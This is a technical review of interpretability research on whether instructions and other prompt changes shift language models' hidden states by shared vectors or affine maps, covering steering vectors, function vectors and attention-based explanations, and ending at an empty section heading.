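Oyama and colleagues point out that the effects of two modifications should add if a linear approximation describes each one. Suppose two changes have adjustable strengths s and t, and the representation depends smoothly on both. The interaction is zero whenever s or t is zero, so for weak changes it is roughly proportional to st. Halving both strengths roughly halves each separate shift but cuts the interaction to about a quarter. Two weak changes will therefore add almost perfectly, however the model represents them.

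The same reasoning applies to Freenor and Alvarez's claim that RISE transformations commute, which they count as strong evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. They support the claim with a theorem in the appendix. Let p and q be the average arrows for two changes, such as negation and politeness. If both arrows are short, applying p then q and applying q then p give points that are at most a constant times |p||q| apart.

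The proof uses only the geometry of the sphere and the smoothness of the rotations or reflections R(n), so the theorem would also hold for two arrows drawn at random. It describes the RISE procedure and is not evidence about how embedding models represent negation or politeness. In the appendix, Freenor and Alvarez call the result local and say it doesn't imply global additive steering.

The arrows may also be too long for the theorem to be very useful. If a base sentence and its rewritten version have a cosine similarity of 0.8, they are 0.64 radians apart. In three dimensions, applying the arrows (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5) to a base sentence at (0, 0, 1) with the reflection version of RISE gives endpoints that differ by 0.28 between the two orders, more than half the length of either arrow. With arrows a tenth as long, the gap is only 0.0026. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the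 arrows are probably almost perpendicular to the sentence vector and to each other, in which case the longer arrows give a gap of about 0.08.

An empirical test would need sentences with two changes, but the dataset gives each base sentence only separate negated, conditional and polite versions. One could add polite negations, for example, and compare their vectors with the two RISE predictions.

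For some pairs of changes, the order in which they are applied should affect a model's representation. Making "The shop opens" conditional on rain and then negating it gives "It isn't true that the shop opens if it rains". Negating it first and then making it conditional gives "If it rains, the shop doesn't open". The first sentence means only that rain doesn't guarantee the shop opens, while the second means the shop stays closed when it rains. An embedding model that gave both sentences the same vector would miss part of their meaning. The order of "in French" and "concisely" doesn't affect meaning in this way.

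### A factorial set of prompts

A factorial design includes every combination of several changes, so it is well suited to measuring interactions between them. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) uses this design in a study of 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Its prompt set has 224 short questions on arithmetic, logic, facts and linguistics, in 14 groups of 16 variants. The variants in a group share the same meaning and one-token answer, and are made by switching four surface factors on or off: a paraphrase, the wording of the constraint on the answer, a preamble of clutter, and an output-format instruction.

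For any two of the four factors, each group yields four interaction vectors, one for each setting of the other two factors. Each pair of factors therefore has 56 vectors across all groups. Their average would show whether the two factors, such as the format instruction and the clutter, interact systematically, and their spread would show how much the interaction depends on the question.

Guda instead used the prompts to measure the number of dimensions along which the states vary appreciably. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Guda reports that changing the surface factors barely altered how the variance was distributed over dimensions, but including more questions with different content spread the variance over more dimensions.

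This would be expected if each surface factor moved all the questions by the same vector, since such a shift leaves the variance within a set of questions unchanged. But a rotation, or a change that swapped the questions' positions, would also leave the distribution of that variance over dimensions unchanged. The finding is compatible with additive shifts but does not measure the interaction. The one-token answers also limit what the set could show about formatting, because they leave almost nothing to format.

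### Repeated and contradictory instructions

Additivity is most likely to fail when two instructions affect the same property of the answer. The simplest case is giving one instruction twice. A translation predicts h + 2b for "Answer in French. Answer in French.", although the second sentence asks for nothing new. An affine map applied twice gives

M(Mh + b) + b = M²h + Mb + b,

which equals Mh + b for every h if M² = M and Mb = 0. The steering rule that Stolfo's group used for format and language has both properties, since setting a component to a fixed level a second time changes nothing. If repeating an instruction hardly moved the last-token state, that would count against the translation version for prompts that already contain the instruction. The affine version would survive.

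Contradictory instructions distinguish the two versions more clearly. Suppose one coordinate tracks the expected length of the answer, and a base prompt has the value 5. Adding only "Be concise" changes it to 1, and adding only "answer at length" changes it to 9. If these are translations by −4 and +4, they cancel, and the prompt with both instructions ends at 5 in either order. If each instruction instead sets the coordinate to its own level, the last one applied determines whether the result is 1 or 9. A model might also follow the first instruction or produce a value in between, so one would have to measure both orders.

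Adding the shifts for "answer in French" and "answer in German" would keep both language components rather than cancel them, but the model normally has to begin its answer in one language. Comparing the model's state when given both instructions with its state when given each one alone would show whether one instruction had overwritten the other.

The output alone can't show whether the two transformations interact. For example, Llama's lower compliance on non-English prompts in the tests by Sterz and colleagues could come from an interaction between the prompt's language and the instruction. A constant shift could also explain it if some prompts start too far from the point at which the output changes language for the shift to carry them past it.

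## Behaviours whose shifts do not agree

Researchers have also computed shifts for attitudes and personality traits, such as a preference for small immediate rewards. For many of these traits, the shifts for different prompts point in quite different directions. Most of this work uses contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced. This method uses many questions, each paired with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that goes against it. For each question, it subtracts the model's state after the second answer from its state after the first. It then adds the average difference to the model's states on new questions.

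One such question offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The two runs differ only in whether the letter A or B follows the question. The shift is therefore between two answers to the same prompt, whereas the shifts for "answer in French" were between two prompts.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They measured how much higher the model scored the answer that shows the behaviour than the other answer. On several datasets, adding the vector reduced this margin for almost half of the questions. The desired answer was labelled A and B equally often in the training pairs, but vectors often worked better for one letter, and which letter depended on the dataset. Datasets that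 steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other, so Tan and colleagues regard steerability as mostly a property of the dataset.

They also took vectors from plain prompts and applied them when a system or user message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on plain prompts usually still worked, but less well on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings. This is a problem for steering, which is often meant to produce behaviour the model wouldn't otherwise show.

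*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines why steering works badly on some datasets, using 36 datasets about assistant behaviour and personality in Llama 2 7B Chat. The two prompts in a training pair could differ in the answer letter, in an instruction for or against the behaviour, in five worked examples, or in any combination of these, which gave seven kinds of pair. Each vector was computed from 250 pairs and tested on 500 other questions.

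Vectors from all seven kinds of pair worked on average, and no kind was clearly best. But 29% to 43% of the test questions moved in the wrong direction, depending on the kind of pair, and the share for single datasets ranged from 3% to 50%. A vector that only pushed the model towards "A" would also fail on half of the questions, so the results on the worst datasets are no evidence that the vector captured the behaviour.

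### Agreement as a predictor

Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors had larger effects on datasets with high directional agreement, and that fewer questions moved the wrong way. Success was also predicted by the separation between the states for answers that show the behaviour and the states for answers that don't. They measured separation by projecting all the states onto the line through the two groups' means, then dividing the distance between the means by the typical spread around them. Braun (2025) reports in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that the rank correlations for agreement and separation are both statistically significant across the 36 datasets.

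Braun's thesis also divides the length of each individual shift by the length of the mean shift, which gives a rough idea of the share that a translation explains. The average ratio was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. For an average ratio r, the explained share can't exceed 1/r², because the mean of the squared lengths is at least the square of the mean length. A translation therefore explains at most about 25% for the most steerable datasets and about 6% for the least steerable. Steering can therefore work fairly well even when most of each shift is specific to the question.

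*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the analysis to six newer models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. It measured steerability by how fast the preference for the desired answer grows with steering strength. The table gives the Pearson correlation of steerability with directional agreement and with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the mean shift divided by the variance within the two groups of states.

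| Model | Directional agreement | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

These correlations pool data across datasets and layers. Over all models, the correlation for directional agreement was still 0.65 after controlling for dataset and 0.68 after controlling for layer.

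The signal-to-noise ratio predicts steering at least about as well as directional agreement, even though only directional agreement depends on how the states are paired. Successful steering may therefore mainly require two well-separated groups of states. This separation is the weaker of the two properties that Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar distinguished in word analogies, and it doesn't require a regular transformation between matched pairs.

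Part of the correlation with effect size may also come from the length of the mean shift. If the individual shifts have similar lengths, their mean is longer when they agree, and Braun added the mean at its full length. A longer vector moves the model further even if its direction is no better. The correlation with the number of questions that moved the wrong way is better evidence, since lengthening a vector doesn't usually reverse its effect.

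Bhattarai and Alhanai also ran a test on synthetic data they had built around a known direction. Directional agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the mean shift matched that direction. This supports using agreement to judge an estimate of a direction, but it can't show that a behaviour has a true direction, because the test assumed one.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports that across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the difference between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with steering success. This doesn't contradict the other results, because the paper didn't measure whether the individual shifts agreed or how much the two groups overlapped.

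Separation is also useful for choosing a layer. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied five behaviours in three models. For multiple-choice questions, trying only the three layers out of 22 with the best separation gave a median of 97% of the improvement available from the best layer. For free text, the figure was 90–100%, depending on which tokens supplied the vector. Predicting success on single examples was harder. It worked for well-separated multiple-choice datasets but was inconsistent for free text.

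The results of Hundia and colleagues also suggest that a dataset may seem hard to steer because researchers used the wrong layer or strength. Tan and colleagues had given the preference for immediate rewards as an example of a behaviour with low steerability, whose questions split into two clusters. Hundia and colleagues chose the layer and strength separately for each behaviour, and raised the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that showed this preference from 24% to 98%. They used different models from Tan and colleagues and only 50 test questions, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

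### The letter hidden in the shift

The multiple-choice format can itself make shifts disagree. When the desired answer is A, the shift contains the difference between reading "A" and reading "B", and when it is B, the shift contains the opposite difference. Let b be the part of the shift due to the behaviour and t the part due to the letter. If each letter is the desired answer equally often, half the shifts are b + t and half are b − t, so their mean is b.

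Suppose b and t are at right angles. If t is 1.7 times as long as b, each shift is about twice as long as the mean, and if t is 3.9 times as long, each shift is about four times as long. Braun measured these same ratios, and here they arise even though the behaviour contributes exactly the same vector to every question. To check how much the letter matters, one could estimate t as half the difference between the average shifts of the two groups, remove it from each shift with the right sign, and score the agreement again.

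Some of Braun's results fit this explanation. Pairs that differ only in an instruction at the start have no answer letter, and their shifts agreed much better. For most datasets, the mean of only ten such shifts had a cosine above 0.95 with the mean of the full set. If the scatter around the mean is random, the squared cosine for n shifts is roughly

nR² / (nR² + 1 − R²),

where R² is the explained share. A cosine of 0.95 with n = 10 gives an R² of about 48%. A translation would thus explain roughly half or more of the shifts between "show this behaviour" and "avoid this behaviour", for the same traits whose answer shifts it explains badly.

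Some of that agreement is trivial, because every pair for a trait contains the same two instructions, and their wording alone contributes a constant difference. Still, these pairs are much more like adding "answer in French" to a prompt than pairs of answers are. The low agreement among the answer pairs is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a user adds an instruction.

Switching to a kind of pair with more directional agreement did not make the vectors more reliable, although among pairs of one kind, agreement predicts which datasets will steer well. Braun concludes that the unreliability comes from how the model represents the behaviour and that better training data can't fix it. The extra agreement may instead have come from the instructions' wording and had little to do with the behaviour. Braun also points out that the format of the test questions may have favoured vectors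 built from answer letters.

### Several vectors for one behaviour

Braun and colleagues found that vectors for the same behaviour, built from different kinds of pair, had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Some of this difference arises because they recorded some states at the end of the question, before the model chooses an answer, and others at the answer letter, after the choice has been made. Even so, the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many combinations. On individual questions the correlations were much more mixed, and a few were negative.

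Two nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect if they share a small component that the later layers respond to. For example, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1. If only the first coordinate affects the answer, they steer equally well. They should then also help and harm the same questions. But the correlations are mixed, so the vectors probably also act through components they don't share.

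It is hard to maintain that each behaviour has one true direction that the average shift reveals, because the average depends on how the researcher elicited the behaviour, and several quite different averages work about equally well. This does not contradict the claim about prompt transformations, which allows a separate vector for each fixed change to the prompt. But the fact that a vector makes the model more short-sighted does not show that the model stores short-sightedness along that vector.

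A direction can also change when the model is trained further. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B and in a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In each version, the difference between the two groups' mean states at the last prompt token gave a direction that separated the groups almost perfectly. But the two versions' directions had an average cosine of only 0.45 across layers, with a minimum of 0.17 in the middle of the network.

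Even within the first version, two methods found directions with a cosine similarity as low as about 0.73 in the middle layers, although both directions separated the groups almost perfectly. Many directions can separate the groups, so the old direction may still work even if the same method finds a different one in the new model. Nabi didn't test this. A classifier that used only word frequencies also reached 96% accuracy, so the direction may largely reflect mathematical vocabulary. Because the problems and the factual questions are unrelated texts, the experiment doesn't test whether a change to a prompt shifts every prompt alike.

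### Curved and input-dependent steering

If one vector doesn't suit every prompt, the obvious remedy is to let the vector depend on the prompt's current state. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does this for models that generate images from text. It learns a curve γ through the model's states and a function that assigns each state a position z on the curve. To strengthen a concept by α, it adds

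γ(z + α) − γ(z).

If the curve is a straight line, this direction is the same vector for every state, which is ordinary steering. If the curve bends, the direction changes along it.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) tested a similar idea on artificial data. It placed two groups of points on a sphere and varied the radius, since a smaller sphere is more strongly curved. Curved steering did better than a fixed vector when the curvature was high. At a given curvature, its advantage grew with the steering strength, because a stronger push in a straight line moves points further off the surface. The data were curved by design, so this result doesn't show whether a language model's traits are curved too.

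For language models, the clearest gain comes from varying the strength of the shift while keeping its direction fixed, as Heyman and Vandeputte did for written instructions. Their gain is also due to training on the desired answers, so it doesn't show that the representation is curved.

A curved path can still fit the affine version of the claim. Suppose states lie on the curve (z, z²) and a transformation increases z by 1. The state (−1, 1) moves to (0, 0), and (0, 0) moves to (1, 1). These two shifts, (1, −1) and (1, 1), are at right angles, but a single affine map, which sends (p, q) to (p + 1, q + 2p + 1), moves every point on the curve correctly. No affine map would work on the curve (z, z³), because the second coordinate of the shift contains a z² term, and z² isn't an affine function of z and z³.

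### A nonlinear code or several behaviours under one name

Braun attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that the model encodes nonlinearly. Tan and colleagues consider this possible, but also suggest that a dataset may combine several behaviours that the model represents separately.

The evidence for a nonlinear code is weak. Disagreement among shifts refutes a shared translation, but Braun didn't fit an affine map, which is the next thing to try. The thesis's linear probes can't show whether the code is linear, even though they separated the two kinds of answer almost completely for even the least steerable datasets. Braun trained the probes on 1,000 states with 4,096 entries each and plotted those same states. With so many dimensions, a probe can separate almost any 1,000 points, however they are labelled.

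A mixture of behaviours can't easily explain these ratios by itself. If a dataset contained k equally common behaviours whose shifts had equal lengths and were at right angles, each shift would be √k times as long as the mean shift. A ratio of 2 would therefore require four unrelated behaviours and a ratio of 4 would require 16, which is a lot for a dataset about one attitude. Smaller mixtures are plausible, along with variation from the answer letters and the content of the questions.

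To test for a mixture, one could sort the questions by subject or by the reason for the answer before looking at any vectors, because grouping vectors by direction always makes them agree better. A set on short-sightedness, for example, might contain questions about money, health and patience. If the dataset mixes a few behaviours, the shifts within each correct group should agree much better, and splitting the groups further should add little. If the behaviour follows a curve, agreement should instead keep rising gradually as one compares questions whose base states are closer together.

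An affine map could fit held-out prompts even when their shifts disagree. This could happen with a mixture or with some curves, because an affine map lets the shift vary with the subject if the base state encodes the subject linearly. If the affine map failed and a large enough nonlinear map succeeded, that would be much better evidence for a nonlinear code than low agreement is.

Nearly every word of an answer expresses the output language, whatever the question, which is not true of most of these traits. A trait may require opposite answers to different questions. In a dataset on willingness to manipulate people, one question is whether the model would say "I will clearly communicate my true motives and intentions". The manipulative answer is "No", but it would be "Yes" for a statement in favour of deceit. The shifts can agree only if the model represents what the answer implies separately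 from the word itself. Among Stolfo's instructions, the request for one of three set replies had the same difficulty, and its shifts did not agree either.

But steering sometimes works at least as well for abstract traits as for surface features. GPT-4.1 gave Bas and Novak's steered model 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 it gave for prompting. Steering also worked well for double spacing, but often did worse than prompting for capital letters. Across all behaviours, steered answers scored 44 for relevance to the question, compared with about 80 for prompted ones, so a high trait score doesn't mean that the vector left the content of the answer unchanged.

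## What the cases share and what that suggests about the model's workings

The six kinds of change don't all test the same claim, because researchers measured different vectors and tried different maps.

| Change | Main studies | Vector measured | Maps tried | Tried in a running model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an instruction on format, length or language | Stolfo and colleagues; Heyman and Vandeputte | last-token state; states along the answer | one direction, with fixed or varying strength | yes |
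| Changing the language of the text | Sterz and colleagues | average over a sentence's tokens | translation; trained affine map | yes |
| Changing the question | Cheng and Kriegeskorte | last-token state | translation, rigid, axis-scaled, affine, nonlinear | yes |
| Rewriting a sentence | Freenor and Alvarez | output of an embedding model | shift along a sphere; one rotation | no |
| Making two changes at once | Oyama and colleagues | log-probabilities of fixed responses | sum of the separate shifts | no |
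| Eliciting a behaviour or trait | Tan and colleagues; Braun and colleagues | state at the answer or at the end of the question | translation | yes |

Only Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared a translation with looser maps on the last-token states of held-out inputs.

Shifts tend to agree across prompts when the requested change is the same for every prompt, as with "use lowercase" and "answer in German". They disagree when the right response depends on the prompt, as with the request for one of three set replies and with many personality traits. The direction of a shift also seems steadier than its length, since the best single-layer imitation of written instructions used one direction but varied its strength from token to token. Any explanation of shared shifts should also account for these differences.

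### One attention head and an appended instruction

At the last position of a prompt, an attention head gives every token i a score sᵢ. It computes the scores from a vector called the query, which depends on the last token's current state. The head then outputs an average of the tokens' value vectors vᵢ, weighted by exp(sᵢ). For the base prompt, the output is

u = Σ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ / E, where E = Σ exp(sᵢ).

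Suppose someone appends an instruction and the query stays the same. The base tokens keep their scores and values, because in a left-to-right model they can't receive information from later text. The instruction's tokens add their own exponentials, with sum E′, to the denominator. They therefore receive the share

A = E′ / (E + E′)

of the attention, and the head's output becomes

(1 − A)u + Av,

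where v is the weighted average of the instruction's value vectors. If A and v are the same for every prompt, the head shrinks every base output by the factor 1 − A and then adds the fixed vector Av. This is an affine map with M = (1 − A)I. It brings the topics closer together without changing their arrangement.

The shift is A(v − u), so it varies with the base output even when A and v are constant. Let m be the average base output and σ² the mean squared distance of the base outputs from m. A translation then explains

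|v − m|² / (|v − m|² + σ²)

of the shifts. The attention share A cancels out. If v is three times as far from m as the base outputs typically are, a translation explains 90%, whether the instruction takes 5% of the attention or 50%. An instruction whose value is unlike anything in the requests will therefore produce shifts that look like a translation, even if the head has halved the differences between topics.

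*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity for prompts that contain worked examples of a task. The identity is exact for any pattern of attention, provided that u is what the head would have produced in the same run if it had ignored the examples. After the first layer, u usually differs from the head's output in a separate run without the examples, because the examples have changed the last token's state and therefore the query.

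### How the shared map breaks down

The instruction's share of attention, A, depends on the request as well as the instruction. If all the attention scores are equal, a three-token instruction gets 3/10 of the attention after a seven-token request and 3/30 after a 27-token request, so its contribution Av is three times as long for the short request. If the base outputs are close to zero, the shifts for the two requests have a cosine of 1, but a single translation accounts for only 80% of them. An affine map can correct for this if the base vector encodes A linearly. It still can't reproduce the term Au, because A and u both vary with the prompt and their product isn't linear.

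The value v can vary too. The tokens of an appended instruction can attend to the request, so by the middle layers "French" may have a different value after a question about Messi than after one about tax law. Putting the instruction first removes this variation, because its tokens then have the same states whatever request follows. But the request's tokens can then attend to the instruction, so their values change instead. Measuring the shifts for both placements could show which source of variation matters more.

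A layer also has many heads, each with its own A. Suppose two heads output 1 and 3 for one prompt and 2 and 2 for another, so both totals are 4. If the instruction halves the first head's output and changes nothing else, the totals become 3.5 and 3. Each head followed a fixed rule, but no single map from the old total to the new one is right for both prompts. Exact ties like this are unlikely in thousands of dimensions, but the example shows that a fixed rule in every head doesn't guarantee one simple map for the residual stream. The feed-forward networks then add nonlinear changes.

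Xiong and colleagues tested how well one set of values could work for all inputs. They ran models on prompts with eight worked examples and recorded 1 − A and Av for every head at every layer and position. They averaged these over 32 inputs and applied the averages to new prompts without examples. In Qwen3 8B, accuracy on a word-translation task was 0% without examples, 68.75% with examples and 67.19% with the averages. For reversing a sequence, the figures were 0%, 67.19% and 60.16%. For these tasks, A and v vary little enough between inputs that their averages recover most of the accuracy gained from examples.

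The researchers also tested the map's two parts, the shrinkage and the added vector, separately in Qwen3 4B, refitting each and applying it only at the fixed tokens of the prompt template. Together, the parts scored 67.19% on translation and 100% on converting text to uppercase, but each alone scored 0% on both tasks. On grade-school mathematics, the shrinkage alone scored 79.83%, about the same as both parts together (79.61%), while the added vector alone lowered accuracy from 74.53% to 34.87%.

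This is evidence that worked examples do more than add a fixed vector to the heads' outputs. The finding may not carry over to an instruction such as "answer in French". Eight examples make up most of the prompt and probably receive most of the attention in many heads, whereas a three-word instruction may receive little, and the shrinkage is small when A is small.

### A stored instruction that later layers use

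The attention calculation shows where a shared shift could come from, but not what the rest of the network does with it. Perhaps the last-token state holds something like a variable for output language, with a value such as "French", and later layers compute the answer based on that value.

The best evidence for such variables comes from prompts with worked examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models lists of examples, such as words paired with their antonyms, and looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer clear. Then they replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that raised this probability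 most. They used ten heads for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

Adding this vector at layer 9 of 28 to the last token of a prompt without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the whole average last-token state instead raised it to only 9.5%. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found a similar effect using the hidden state at the separator after the examples.

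A function vector seems to start a computation that the later layers carry out. No fixed vector can turn every word's representation into that of its antonym, because adding it twice would have to lead from "hot" to "cold" and back to "hot", and only the zero vector does that. Yet one function vector made GPT-J give the right antonym for 48% of words, so the model must work out each word's particular antonym after the vector is added. The vector's effect also fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, as expected if further layers need to act on it.

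Some of these vectors can also be recombined. Todd and colleagues built a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list" by adding the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first country" and subtracting the one for "copy the first item". It reached 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten worked examples. A vector built the same way for translating the last word into French reached 6%, compared with 45% for the worked examples. The model may store "which item" and "what to do with it" separately for some tasks, but apparently not for all.

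The method doesn't work equally well everywhere. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors and task vectors capture similar information, but that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes naturally occurring task vectors as often weak and mixed with information about the query. In Xiong's tests on Qwen3 8B, a function vector reached only 21.09% accuracy at reversing sequences, about a third of what the examples themselves gave.

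### Whether instructions and examples give the same vector

Unlike the instruction "answer in French", worked examples require the model to infer the task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) therefore extracted function vectors from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They used 50 datasets and mainly Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In place of shuffled examples, they used three kinds of uninformative text: random tokens of similar probability, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks.

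Adding an instruction vector to a prompt without instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The top 20 attention heads for instruction vectors and the top 20 for example vectors had seven heads in common in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter models. This overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger models' 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average. But most heads in each set are specific to either instructions or examples.

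In the shared heads, the average outputs for instructions and examples became more similar in later layers. Using both vectors usually worked better than using either alone, which Davidson and colleagues take as a sign that the vectors carry complementary information. They add that doubling one vector did about as well for some models, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention.

If there is a stored variable, the model doesn't encode it in one standard way. A vector from the instruction "answer in French" probably won't match a vector from example questions with French answers, even if both make the model answer in French.

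### Roles and fillers

A stored variable needs a format, and one proposal about the format predicts constant shifts. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose that models represent structured content as pairs of a role and a filler. In "the actor will see the chef", "actor" fills the subject role. The vector for a sentence is

h = W Σ (fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

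where fᵢ and rᵢ are vectors for a filler and its role, fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ is the list of all products of their entries, and W and b are fixed. Replacing the filler f with f′ in role r changes h by

W[(f′ − f) ⊗ r].

All the other terms cancel, so the shift is the same for every sentence in which f′ replaces f.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to sentences built from five verbs, with 77 occupations as subjects and objects. It explained over 90% of the variation among the sentence vectors of three embedding models, and over 60% of the variation in the states of three language models at the final full stop. In the embedding model ModernBERT, the same change of subject shifted the vectors of different sentences in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.89. The sentences all follow one short template, and the formula leaves up to 40% of the variation in the language models unexplained, so interactions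 between the words could still be considerable.

The formula predicts that an instruction shifts every prompt by the same vector only if it replaces the same filler in each. Suppose one role is the output language. The initial filler for an English request is presumably English, so "answer in French" replaces the same filler every time and the shift is constant. Now suppose another role is formatting, and its initial filler is "bullet points" for a request for facts and "plain lines" for a poem. "Use bullet points" would then shift the two prompts differently, although both end up with the same filler. An affine map can fit this by clearing the role's part of the vector and writing the new filler there.

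### A direction that only promotes the first words of the answer

A shift that affects only the first token of the answer could also explain many of the results. The model uses the last-token state to predict that token, so a French instruction could raise the scores of common opening words such as "Lionel" or "Le" without storing anything about French in general. Once the model has written a few French words, those words are enough to keep it writing French. The JSON vector that promoted opening brackets might work this way.

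*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a reason to expect shared directions of this kind. A transformer computes its output scores by multiplying the final state by a fixed matrix, and attention heads also move information with fixed matrices. Such a matrix can recover a feature in every context only if the feature lies in the same directions in every context. The researchers also removed this constraint from the output of a small transformer by replacing the output matrix with a nonlinear network, and trained the model to divide whole numbers modulo 97. It reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe of the same states reached only about 20%. In other runs the model learned a regular circular arrangement, and the probe succeeded.

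The theorem assumes that one linear readout works in all contexts, so its conclusion is close to its premise. It also concerns only the readout direction, not the whole shift. It can therefore explain why the shifts for different prompts share a component, but it doesn't require that component to be a large part of each shift.

Todd and colleagues tested whether the words a function vector promotes explain its effect. They converted each vector into scores for GPT-J's 50,000 tokens and built a new vector that reproduced the scores of the top 100. Accuracy fell from 44.7% to 4.8% for English to French, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for countries and capitals, so the promoted words account for more of the effect there. When the new vector had to match the scores of all the tokens, accuracy for French recovered to 42.0%. This recovery is little evidence that promoted words explain the effect,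 because matching 50,000 scores nearly fixes the direction of a vector with 4,096 entries.

Depth also helps distinguish the two explanations. A direction that promotes words should work well right up to the last layer, while a stored instruction should stop working after the layers that use it. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) give an example of the first pattern in *Transformer Field Theory*. They took the difference between the last-token states for "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is" and added it to the Spain prompt, repeating this for 20 pairs of countries in two GPT-2 models. Adding the difference had little effect in early layers but worked near the end of the network, where the state probably contains the answer "Paris" itself. Function vectors show the opposite pattern, with their strongest effects in early and middle layers.

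For "answer in French", one could add the average shift only at the last prompt token and force the answer to begin with "Lionel Messi", which is the same in both languages. If the model continues in French, later tokens must have got the instruction from the altered state through attention, so the shift can't have worked only by making French first words more likely. If the model continues in English, the shift more likely just promoted those first words, though the model might also have stored an instruction that it could use only at that position.

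### A local approximation that any smooth network would show

A third possibility requires no special feature of language models. Suppose that g is any smooth function that relates base states to transformed states, and that the base prompts in an experiment all lie near some state h₀. Then

g(h) ≈ g(h₀) + J(h − h₀),

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of g's derivatives at h₀. This is an affine map, so an affine fit will succeed on any sufficiently narrow collection. The shift itself can be large, because only the distance between the base prompts has to be small.

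Research on how models recall facts uses the same formula. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) approximate the step from a subject such as "Miles Davis" to an object such as "trumpet" by an affine map Ws + b, where s is the subject's state in a middle layer. They compute W from the model's derivatives, averaged over a few subjects. Unlike a fitted matrix with millions of free entries, this W can't succeed by memorising the training pairs.

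Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, applied the method to GPT-J with up to 40 relations of 50 word pairs each. They counted a prediction as correct if its top word matched the model's. The affine map succeeded on 95% of pairs for 14 relations between word forms, such as plurals, and on 61% for the other relations. Without the constant b, the figures were 90% and 40%. Adding a constant vector alone couldn't reproduce the word forms. In Llama 7B, the constant mattered much more for recalling an object's colour, where removing it lowered the score from 70% to 19%.

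These scores measure whether the top word is right, and an inaccurate vector can still produce the right top word. Xia and Kalita got their best results by multiplying W by 7. If the model's computation were exactly affine, its derivatives would give W at the right scale and the factor would be 1. Both teams explain that normalisation inside the network distorts the scale, which is a nonlinear effect. Xia and Kalita also didn't check whether the map could be used to change the model's answers.

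Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez measured how far local linearity extends in GPT-2. They added vectors of increasing length to the last token's representation at layer 7 and compared the change in the output with a straight-line prediction. The deviation mostly stayed below 20% for small additions and grew for larger ones. Over the same range, adding two vectors together had roughly the sum of their separate effects. The effects of the country differences were close to what the model's derivatives predicted. As with other weak changes, a nearly linear response doesn't show that the model uses the added directions as variables.

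A researcher can distinguish a local approximation from a map that holds for all prompts by varying how widely the base prompts are spread. The error of a local approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance from h₀, so doubling the spread multiplies the squared error by about 16 and the squared spread by 4. The error as a share of the variation should therefore quadruple, whereas it stays the same if the relationship is affine. A researcher could fit the map for "answer in French" on requests about footballers, then about people in general, then about everything, with enough prompts each time that sampling error doesn't dominate. The translation's score dropped when Cheng and Kriegeskorte moved from stories to passages in other styles, which suggests that this test would find some growth in the error's share of the variation.

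These explanations can all be partly true. A model might store the output language in its middle layers and use it near the end to make words in that language more likely, while a narrow test collection makes the process look more regular than it is. The function-vector results make it unlikely that promoting the first words fully explains tasks such as translation. For markdown and conciseness, nobody appears to have run the tests that would distinguish between these explanations.

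### Why a good linear fit does not reveal the computation

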